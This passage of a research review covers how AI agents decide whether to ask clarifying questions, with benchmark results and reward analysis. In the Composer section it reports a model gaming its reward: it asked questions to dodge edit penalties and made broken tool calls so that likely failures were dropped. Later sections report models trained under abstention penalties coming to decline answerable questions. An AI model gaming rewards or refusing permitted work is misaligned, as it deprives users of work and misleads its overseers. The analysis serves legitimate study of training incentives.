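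Five models had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The user knew the deleted details and left everything else to the agent's judgement. The upper rows of the table show the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

| | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
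| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| *Tasks with an outcome-critical gap* | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| *Tasks with a benign gap* | 20% | 18% | 35% |

The last two rows limit how closely these rates can match the need for help. On SWE-Bench Pro, the missing detail made a difference at least some of the time in 65% of the tasks, and the gap was benign in the rest. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, so even if it asked every time the answer could have mattered, it also asked in nearly half of the attempts with a benign gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts, although 31% of the tasks had an outcome-critical gap, meaning that agents had always failed without the answer. Even if it asked only in those tasks, it failed to ask in nearly two thirds of its attempts at them.

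The pass rates suggest that Sonnet would have completed more tasks if it had asked more often. Over three attempts, GPT-5.2 passed 69% of the incomplete software tasks when it could not ask and 91% when it could. Sonnet passed 79% either way, compared with 96% of the original tasks. It could have received the replies that helped GPT-5.2, but it seldom asked. It also had less to gain, because it passed more of the incomplete tasks than GPT-5.2 when neither could ask.

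Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet how busy the user was. In 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor sitting by to answer, and 124 when it described an executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The supervisor's replies raised the share of subgoals Sonnet reached by 25.6 percentage points, and the executive's raised it by 16.7. The 142 extra questions therefore added about 9 points. Whether they were worth asking depends on how much asking burdens the user, which the experiment did not measure. Sonnet adjusted in the direction the break-even rule requires, averaging 0.99 questions per attempt when the gap was outcome-critical and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the executive was busy.

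### Chat assistants

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models as chat assistants, without tools or a task to carry out. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, each with an open-ended question that leaves out crucial information. The assistant sends one reply, which OpenAI's o3 grades. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. A reply that asks a question, but not about the most important missing information, loses four.

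The average score was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% and, according to Sturgeon and colleagues, almost never asked. Four of the newest models at the time, GPT-5 with and without extended reasoning, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. The scores are averages of points, so 62% does not mean that the assistant asked in 62% of its replies.

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 66.9%. Its score dropped with almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. A model that scores high in a chat without added instructions may therefore score lower in a product, where it usually receives long ones.

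The conversation ends with the assistant's reply, so the test cannot measure whether asking a question led to a better answer. The grading assumes that a question is the best response to an incomplete message, though Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may know the message is vague and still prefer an immediate answer based on some assumptions.

### Requests in people's own words

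The most recent measurements, from October 2026, come from agents that operate a web browser. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 tasks with precise instructions and used a language model to rewrite each request as four different people might phrase it. A retired person with little technical experience, for example, might describe a situation and leave out the name of the website. Details are missing because the simulated person would not think to mention them, not because they were deliberately removed. The agent can ask up to five questions to find them out.

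Thirty-eight of the tasks require the agent to find and compare information on live websites. For each of nine models, the table gives the share of runs on these tasks in which the model asked at least once, first for the rewritten requests and then for the original instructions.

| Model | Asks, rewritten request | Asks, original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% |
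| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, asked in more than 5% of the runs with rewritten requests. Astra asked almost as often when it had the full instructions, so there is no sign that missing details prompted its questions, though with only 38 runs on the original requests, chance could be hiding a real difference. On the other 36 tasks, which involve actions such as sending an email or booking a room, the rates for rewritten requests ranged from 2.8% to 53.5%, partly because some users had said they wanted to review the result first.

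A language model also sorted the 609 questions that the nine agents asked across all 74 tasks. Of these, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had no connection with any requirement of the task. Omissions accounted for 15% of Astra's 158 questions and 27% of Claude Opus 5.5's 122. Some of the questions that weren't about omissions may have been requests for confirmation, which can be useful even when the answer adds nothing new.

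The agents' average completion score fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten requests. Asking well would have recovered only part of that loss. Among the information runs that scored lower than the original, 77% missed something the user had mentioned, and 46% missed something the user had never mentioned (some runs missed both).

### Claude Code in ordinary use

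The figures so far come from simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions with real users from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but its requests for clarification rose faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

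New users, with about ten sessions of experience, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They probably interrupt more because they watch the work instead of approving every action in advance.

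Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to collect test results or other diagnostic information in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to obtain passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. Clarifying questions in the sense used here therefore make up about half of the stops. A missing password is easier to notice than most gaps in HiL-Bench, because the agent cannot continue without it and will almost certainly detect the problem.

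Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give a hint of how often it should have asked for help. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share holds for both new and experienced users, they interrupted for this reason in about 2% to 3% of turns. Not all of these are under-escalation, since Claude may have had good reason to be confident or may have been about to ask. The figure also omits wrong guesses that nobody noticed in time.

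Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, that some of its questions may be unnecessary, and that product features, such as a mode where Claude plans before acting, may affect how often it asks. Anthropic makes Claude and trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the company has an interest in the result. Outsiders cannot inspect the sessions.

### Why the figures differ

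These measurements range from 0% to 97%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and in how often the agents had something to ask about.

| Measurement | Source of the gaps | Chance to ask | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elfeki and colleagues | Annotators plant three to five in every task | Dedicated tool, fixed replies | Gaps resolved and questions on target |
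| Trinh and colleagues | The same tasks | The product's own tool, then an added one | Tasks passed |
| Pu and colleagues | A model deletes one or two details, a quarter of them harmless | Dedicated tool | Attempts with at least one question |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | A model writes an incomplete message | One reply, with no answer to follow | Points from a grader |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated people phrase the request | Dedicated tool, up to five questions | Runs with at least one question |
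| Anthropic | Real users phrase the request | Built into the product | Stops and interruptions |

How often an agent appears to ask depends a good deal on whether the rate is measured per turn or per job. If an agent asks in 5% of its turns, at random, and each job takes 20 turns, it will ask at least once in about 64% of jobs.

A chat assistant also has an easier time with missing information, because it has only the user's message and the detail is absent from the start. An agent can search files and web pages, where it may find the answer or a plausible substitute. The low rates of asking on software tasks in both HiL-Bench and LHAW fit this explanation, although GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts under the same conditions.

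A low rate of asking may be right. If 5% of tasks contain a gap worth asking about, an agent that asks in 5% of tasks could be asking in all of those tasks or in none of them. Telling these cases apart requires the agent's chance of success without asking (p), its chance after asking (r), and the burden of asking.

HiL-Bench nearly fixes the first two. Its limit on passes without asking keeps p at or below about 0.05, and the lowest pass rate in the table for agents given all the facts is 64%. If a finished task is worth 1 and a failure does no further harm, asking is worthwhile as long as the questions together reduce that value by less than 0.59, or about 0.15 each for four gaps. Few users would think a short question takes away more than that, so nearly every gap an agent misses there is a case of under-escalation. But this follows from how HiL-Bench selects its tasks, and it doesn't show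 how often such gaps occur in ordinary work.

Li and colleagues tested whether more questions would help on the browser tasks by running GPT-6 Astra again on all 74 and requiring it to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, the share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100%, but the completion score fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a change that could be due to chance. On average, r was no higher than p, so by the break-even rule the extra questions were not worthwhile, even without a penalty for asking.

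The simulated users may partly explain these results. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers to the nine agents added details that were not in the original task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, and every run failed because the website had data only for 2024. When Astra had to ask about action tasks whose original instructions were already complete, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because it followed new conditions that the simulated user had made up. A real person who knew what they wanted might have given better answers, and those answers would have helped more when the agent asked about something the person had left out.

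## Noticing that something is missing and acting on it

An agent that guesses the time zone for the sales report may not have noticed that "business day" could mean more than one thing. Or it may have written in its reasoning that the time zone was unclear and then used UTC anyway. Elfeki and colleagues found Claude doing something similar in some HiL-Bench attempts, where it described itself as stuck and then submitted its work. Under the break-even rule, noticing a gap lowers the agent's estimate of p, and acting on the gap means comparing that estimate with the threshold.

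Whether an agent fails to notice missing information or notices but doesn't ask may point to the cause. If rewards discourage asking, the agent should notice gaps and still not ask about them, whereas an agent that lacks the ability to detect gaps should fail to notice them. A better reward or a firmer instruction might be enough to correct an agent that already notices, but it would make one that doesn't notice ask more often without asking at the right moments.

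### Labelling a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models the same 1,000 factual questions under two prompts. The questions come from the AmbigQA dataset, which marks 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" would be ambiguous because different actresses had the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. One prompt told the model to answer the question, and a second model then checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question, even alongside an answer. The other prompt explained ambiguity and told the model to label the question as ambiguous or not. The table shows six of the ten models.

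| Model | Labels ambiguous questions as ambiguous | Labels clear questions as ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
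| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions when prompted to look for ambiguity, but asked for clarification on 0.5% of them when prompted to answer. None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 5%. Su and Cardie conjecture that training rewards answers people rate as helpful, so models learn not to show their doubts, but they did not train any models to test this.

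The gap between 80% and 0.5% doesn't show that GPT-4o knew which questions were ambiguous and failed to act on it, because it also labelled 62% of the clear questions as ambiguous. When each model's accuracy is averaged over the two kinds of question, the ten models score between 51% and 62%, and random guessing would score 50%. In this sample, 57.5% of the questions are ambiguous, and the share rises only to about 66% among those GPT-4.1 labelled as ambiguous. If only 16% of questions were ambiguous, as in the financial dataset used to train CIGAsk, about 22% of those GPT-4.1 flagged would be ambiguous, so a model that asked whenever it applied this label would mostly ask needless questions.

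Models can also correctly label a question as ambiguous but misidentify why it is. Among the questions they labelled correctly, they attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several people or things more often than human annotators did. They seldom mentioned scope, such as whether someone asking where the First World War was fought wants a continent or a battle, so some of their clarifying questions would have been about the wrong thing.

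Su and Cardie repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages attached. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%, and GPT-4o stopped asking. In the labelling test, most models became more likely to label a question clear. GPT-4o wrongly labelled 36% of the clear questions ambiguous, down from 62%, but it also recognised only 62% of the ambiguous ones, down from 80%. Su and Cardie conclude that the passages act as a cue that a question has an answer. Even so, nine of the ten models became slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, measured by accuracy averaged over the two kinds. They did so while asking less, which suggests that a model's ability to notice ambiguity can change independently of how often it asks.

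Some of that drop in asking may have been reasonable, since the passages also made most models' answers more accurate, and a higher p favours answering. The prompt also told the models to answer, and nobody was there to reply to questions, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence of how often the same models would ask a user who could reply.

### Decisions with the odds and costs supplied

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how uncertain each case was, which largely removed the need to notice that something was missing. Eight models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each case came with a hint about the accuracy of a simple rule, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After the model made its prediction, a second message let it either act on the prediction or pass the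 decision to a person.

At first the prompt did not mention costs. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's choices to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and 56% and 81% for a small and a large version of Qwen3.5. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so on the fitted line the model would escalate more often than not even at 100% accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself. A threshold of 53% suits errors about twice as costly as an escalation, and 91% suits errors about eleven times as costly. But the thresholds are hard to reconcile with the idea that training leaves all models reluctant to escalate. When escalation was one of two options given to them, four of the eight models preferred it even at about 90% accuracy. By contrast, the agents in the previous section had to think of asking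 for themselves, and many of them hardly ever did.

The researchers then stated that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the optimal threshold at 75%. The table shows how often two of the models made the optimal choice, with and without extended reasoning, where the model works through the problem at length before replying.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
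| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and extended reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without a stated cost, the models could not infer which threshold the researchers would apply, so the low scores in those rows are not really errors. Qwen's 63.9% is more informative because the model had both numbers it needed and still hardly improved until it could reason at length. Noticing the uncertainty was not enough. The model may simply not have done the calculation, so the failure need not reflect a learned aversion to escalating.

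Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, almost eliminated the problem. Each example took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1, the cost of escalating. At 80% accuracy and a cost ratio of 4, for instance, the expected cost of acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. After training, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every dataset and with every wording of the costs, even when predicting which film a person would prefer, a task it had not trained on.

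Without the hints, the trained model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. As a result, its decisions at a cost ratio of 4 were right only 48% to 68% of the time. The fine-tuning had taught it to act on a known p but not to estimate it. The untrained models also estimated their own accuracy badly. Judging by how often they escalated without a hint, they were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

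### Acting without a task

An agent is rarely told p and has to work out from the situation that something is missing. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by replacing the whole task description with "xxxx". They took 400 moments from partway through tasks in three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). The model could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the rules. They prompted it to write out its thinking and then either take an action or ask the user a question.

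Five models gave ten responses at each moment. The table shows how many responses took an action, and how many of those acknowledged that the task was missing or unclear.

| Model | Acts: ALFWorld | Acts: ScienceWorld | Acts: WebShop | Acknowledges: ALFWorld | Acknowledges: ScienceWorld | Acknowledges: WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
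| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% | 91.9% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 36.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 96.4% | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 69.0% | 48.5% |

DeepSeek acknowledged the missing task in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions and went ahead each time. GPT-5.4, which classified the responses, judged that all 920 actions depended on what the user wanted. In one of Qwen3.5-Plus's responses, grey was already selected from the previous step on a page selling curtains. The model wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal, reasoned that grey must be a requirement because it had already clicked that option, and bought the curtains.

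These models noticed the problem without being prompted to look for it and had the option of asking, so this is better evidence of noticing without asking than the AmbigQA results. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are harder to interpret. Its responses contained a median of 106 characters of analysis, compared with about 3,000 for DeepSeek, so it may have noticed far more than it wrote down. Some of the actions were also harmless, because opening a cupboard to look inside can serve many goals.

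Models were much less likely to ask when the next step looked obvious. In ALFWorld, for example, the obvious next step for an agent that had just picked up an object and arrived at a closed safe was to open the safe. In situations like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. It had equally little information about the user's goal in both cases. The models were also more likely to acknowledge that the task was missing when they faced an open choice. A plausible next step therefore seems to make models less likely both to notice that something is missing and to ask about it. This would be a serious weakness in coding, where a plausible next step is nearly always available.

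### A separate agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave a separate agent the job of noticing missing information. They removed details from the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt them. A single agent that wrote the code and could also ask questions resolved 61.20% of the tasks. A pair of agents, one writing the code and the other looking only for missing information, resolved 69.40%.

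A blog article, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), summarises further results from the revised version of the paper. Claude resolved 54.80% of the tasks when it could not ask and 70.40% when it had the full instructions. The missing details reduced its success rate by 15.6 percentage points. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points by asking, and the pair recovered 14.6.

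The pair also chose sensibly when to ask. It asked no questions on 31.2% of the tasks and resolved 76.9% of those, about the same as an agent that could not ask (77.6%). On the remaining tasks, asking raised the implied success rate from about 44% to 66%. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, after it had committed to an approach, while the pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also resolved 69.40% of the tasks but would have demanded much more from a user. It asked on 87% of the tasks and averaged almost nine questions per task, compared with about three per queried task for Claude.

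Both setups used the same Claude model with the same training, so the 8.2-point difference can't be explained by a change in reward or underlying ability. Claude could evidently spot many of the gaps, but less reliably while it was also writing code. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, since a second agent reads through the work again.

A separate detector still misses some gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often failed to ask necessary questions on another set of coding tasks. *Ambig-DS* (2026) found that agents working on data science tasks could use the answers they received but could not reliably tell when to ask. It tested one prompt that encouraged questions and another that discouraged them. With either prompt, every model asked at the wrong times on at least one of its two sets of tasks. If the agents had been noticing the gaps but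 holding back, encouraging questions should have helped more.

### Incentives, ability and the effect of the prompt

Prompted recognition may overstate what a model notices by itself. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous already raises the possibility, so the model only has to answer yes or no. An agent in the middle of a repair has to consider that possibility unprompted while attending to the files and the last error message. On this reading, the models in Su and Cardie's experiment answered directly because they had not considered ambiguity, not because they were hiding it. The false alarms fit this account, as does the improvement when an agent's only task is to look for gaps. But it can't explain why DeepSeek wrote that the task was missing and carried on anyway.

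A fairer test would examine what agents write when nobody mentions ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses by whether they ask a question, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of noticing that something is missing. An agent that states an assumption has noticed the gap but not asked about it, which may be the right choice if the user can easily correct the assumption. The test should also include complete requests, so that false alarms count against the agent. Matsnev (2026) does this in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* by removing details from only half of the tasks.

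Agents therefore sometimes fail to notice that information is missing, and sometimes notice but don't ask. Weak detection probably accounts for more of the failures to ask than the contrast in Su and Cardie's results suggests. It is harder to tell whether rewards are responsible. An agent that notices a gap and carries on may have learned that asking brings no reward, but it may also be imitating training examples in which each step followed smoothly from the last.

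Training can also make an agent worse at noticing that something is missing, so an agent that misses a gap has not necessarily reached the limit of its ability. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on examples with complete task descriptions and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text it has read. During training, attention to the task description generally fell and attention to the current situation rose. The researchers then replaced the task description with a different one that made the next action in the original example wrong. In most settings, the longer a model had trained, the more often it took that action anyway. One model correctly restated its task, which was to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Reinforcement learning had similar effects on attention and behaviour in the one model they tested, which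 had 4 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent this by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. For each example, they measured how much the model's probability of giving the recorded response fell when they replaced the task with a similar one, and penalised the model if this drop became smaller than it was at the start of training. For Qwen3-8B, average success on unfamiliar kinds of tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Those tasks came with complete instructions, so the gain does not show whether the model would also ask more often when instructions are incomplete.

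## How free requests and punished errors teach agents to ask too much

Most of the agents described so far asked too little, but a reward can also lead an agent to ask too much. Under the break-even rule, an agent should ask when p < 1 − c/(V + L). The threshold approaches 1 as the cost of asking, c, falls to zero or as the harm from an error, L, grows. With V = 1 and c = 0.5, raising L from 4 to 49 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99.

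An agent that asks this often is behaving correctly if questions burden real users as little as the reward assumes. A simulated user has no other work to interrupt, so a designer can easily leave c at zero. Suppose the true value of c is 0.5, with V = 1 and L = 4. An agent trained with c at zero will still ask when it is 99% sure of the time zone. Asking earns 0.5 under the true value of c, while acting alone would have earned 0.95 on average.

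Doubtful replies limit the effect. If the user's answers lead to success only 90% of the time, an agent that is 95% sure should act even when questions are free. Unfinished work has the opposite effect when the agent can hand over the whole task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior model that can pass its task to a senior one, and sets the threshold at

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

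where q is the senior's reliability, γ the price of escalating, κ the price of each step the junior takes, and T − t the number of steps left. L here is the whole loss from a wrong result. With q = 0.95, γ = 0.5, L = 5 and κ = 0.01, the junior should escalate below 0.85 at the last step, but below 0.91 with 30 steps to go, because handing over spares it the remaining work.

### How a question shields an agent from a penalty

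These thresholds assume that somebody replies and the agent then finishes the job. A question can also pay off when nothing useful follows it. Suppose that scoring stops when the agent asks, and the attempt gets 0. Acting alone earns pV − (1 − p)L, so asking scores higher whenever

p < L/(V + L).

With L = 0, the agent should never ask, so the same environment discourages questions when training rewards only finished tasks. With V = 1 and L = 4, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure, and with L = 99, whenever it is less than 99% sure. The user's reply isn't part of the comparison, so asking becomes a form of abstention, and a vague question protects the agent from the penalty as well as a good one does.

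### Composer's falling editing rate

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, provides a commercial example of this pattern. It trains its own coding model, Composer, partly on the reactions of real users. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests the updated model before releasing it. A full cycle takes about five hours. This approach is attractive because it needs no simulated user, and a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

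Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to the user's code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour.

Composer had avoided bad scores in a similar way before. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those tasks never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

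Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. A suitable reward would favour asking over making a very risky edit, but favour editing once only fairly safe edits remained. They write that, because of a quirk in their reward, "the incentive never reverses". They don't describe the quirk, but a small example shows how this could happen. Suppose Composer could make four edits, which users would accept with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 70% and 40%. The table shows the expected score under three possible rewards as Composer replaces the edits with questions, starting with the riskiest edit.

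| Edits replaced by questions | Total score (accepted +1, rejected −1) | Average score per edit made | Penalties only (accepted 0, rejected −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0.48 | −1.05 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 |

If the reward is the total score, asking one question helps, but asking another lowers the expected reward because the next edit is worth more than zero. If the reward is the average score, dropping the riskiest remaining edit always helps, however safe that edit is. If the reward consists only of penalties, every edit carries some risk and none brings a gain, so the best policy is to write no code. Cursor's reward may have resembled either of the last two or something else.

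Users who get questions instead of code will presumably complain, and a reward that gave their complaints enough weight would have reversed the incentive. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with exploiting its reward, but in this case users' reactions evidently did not stop the decline, and the company had to step in. Cursor is the only source for the case and has not published the reward function, so outsiders can't check the cause or reproduce the effect. The case is still the most direct evidence that a training reward has made a widely used agent ask too much.

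### How punishing errors can lead a model to decline everything

Composer's reward had a flaw that its designers could correct, but training can also go wrong under a reward that looks sound. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the scoring rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A rational agent follows Chow's rule and answers only when its probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.82 when λ = 4.5.

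Training changes a model's behaviour in small steps that each raise the average score a little, rather than moving it straight to the best policy. Suppose 80% of the questions are hard and the model gets 25% of them right, while the other 20% are easy and it gets 95% right. At λ = 4.5, answering a hard question scores −3.13 on average, and answering an easy one +0.73.

| Policy | Average score per question |
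|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Decline everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 |

The rational policy is to answer only the easy questions. But declining every question brings 94% of the possible improvement, and the model can learn to do that just by becoming less willing to answer. If its willingness to answer could be adjusted separately for each question, training would lower it for the hard questions, raise it for the easy ones and arrive close to Chow's rule. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so the strong pressure to decline the hard questions also makes it decline the easy ones.

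Once the model rarely answers, it is slow to recover. Let v be the number inside the model that sets its willingness to answer, and let σ(v) be the resulting probability of answering, which runs from 0 to 1 as v rises. The push that the reward exerts on v is

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [p − (1 − p)λ].

The bracketed term is the average score from answering. For an easy question it is positive and pushes the model towards answering. The factor in front shrinks as the probability of answering falls. When the model answers only once in a thousand attempts, the factor is about 0.001, so the model learns very little about answering.

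Engineers usually expect another part of the training to prevent such extremes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty subtracts from the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model, and the coefficient β sets its strength. If the original model had willingness v₀, the penalty pulls v back with a force of

β × σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × (v − v₀).

This contains the same shrinking factor, so the pull toward the original model weakens along with the push from the reward. The penalty is also too small to rule out declining every question. If the original model answered 88% of the questions, declining all of them has a KL of about 2.1. At β = 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues call typical, this subtracts only 0.11 from the reward. By comparison, the model in the example above that answered 88% of all the questions was losing about 2.1 in reward per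 question.

Measuring the KL in the reverse direction would prevent total silence, because the reverse KL grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero. A bonus for varied output, also a common safeguard, wouldn't prevent it, because the bonus's effect on v is multiplied by the same shrinking factor.

Meanwhile, the average reward rises from well below zero toward zero as the model stops answering, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time. An engineer watching only the reward would see steady improvement. To notice the problem, the engineer would have to track separately how often the model answered, much as monitoring revealed Composer's falling editing rate.

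Che and colleagues prove this for a simplified model under three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited set of parameters that controls the model's willingness to answer, and abstaining must be an action the model chooses during training. Removing any one condition prevents the collapse in the cases they analyse. The silent state isn't permanent, but the model can take an extremely long time to leave it.

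### How the threshold moves from 0.82 to 0.5

GRPO can also change the rule that the model learns. Its standard form takes the difference between each attempt's score and the group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose a model that rarely answers makes eight attempts at a question, answering once and abstaining seven times. Each abstention scores 0. The answer scores 1 if correct and −4.5 if wrong, but after the division these count as +2.65 and −2.65.

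Once answers become rare, the size of the penalty no longer affects training. A wrong answer counts as much as a correct one, as if λ were 1, so training favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time. For λ = 4.5, the effective threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.5. Training then encourages the model to answer questions it gets right 70% of the time, even though those answers lose 0.65 points on average.

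If answers to such a question become common again, groups contain several of them, the size of the penalty matters again, and training lowers the answering rate. Considered separately, each question with p between 0.5 and 0.82 therefore settles at a rate of about one answer per group. The choice of λ has little effect on that rate. If the algorithm subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, the threshold stays at 0.82. Some GRPO variants discard groups in which all scores are equal and sample new ones, but this fixes neither problem.

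### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5 models answering trivia questions. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. Four fifths of the training questions were hard ones that the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and it got the rest right at least 90% of the time. The training method did not divide by the standard deviation, so that step cannot have caused the result.

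In all three runs, the model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly stopped answering easy questions. On 500 that it had not trained on, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the drop on the easy ones, as the theory predicts. At the end of the main runs, the push from the reward measured zero and the pull from the KL penalty was almost zero.

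The researchers ran the 7-billion-parameter model only once. Even before training, it declined about half of the questions it could answer when given the option. Its probability of answering the easy questions collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, so a team that stopped training at step 5,000 would have had a model that declined nearly every question it could answer. The median probability recovered to 1.0 by the end of training, but the mean was only 0.65, so many questions remained unanswered.

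These experiments cover one family of models and short factual questions, in a mixture designed so that answering all of them would earn no net reward. The models also abstained by outputting a single symbol. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, report a similar drift in models that decline in words. They trained two models on the Natural Questions dataset, scoring a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Early in training, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell, and the models often came to abstain on every question.

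They traced this to how GRPO compares attempts within a group. Early in training, many groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. If six of eight attempts are wrong and two abstain, the average is −0.75, so both abstentions score 0.75 above it and become more likely, even though the model might have found a correct answer.

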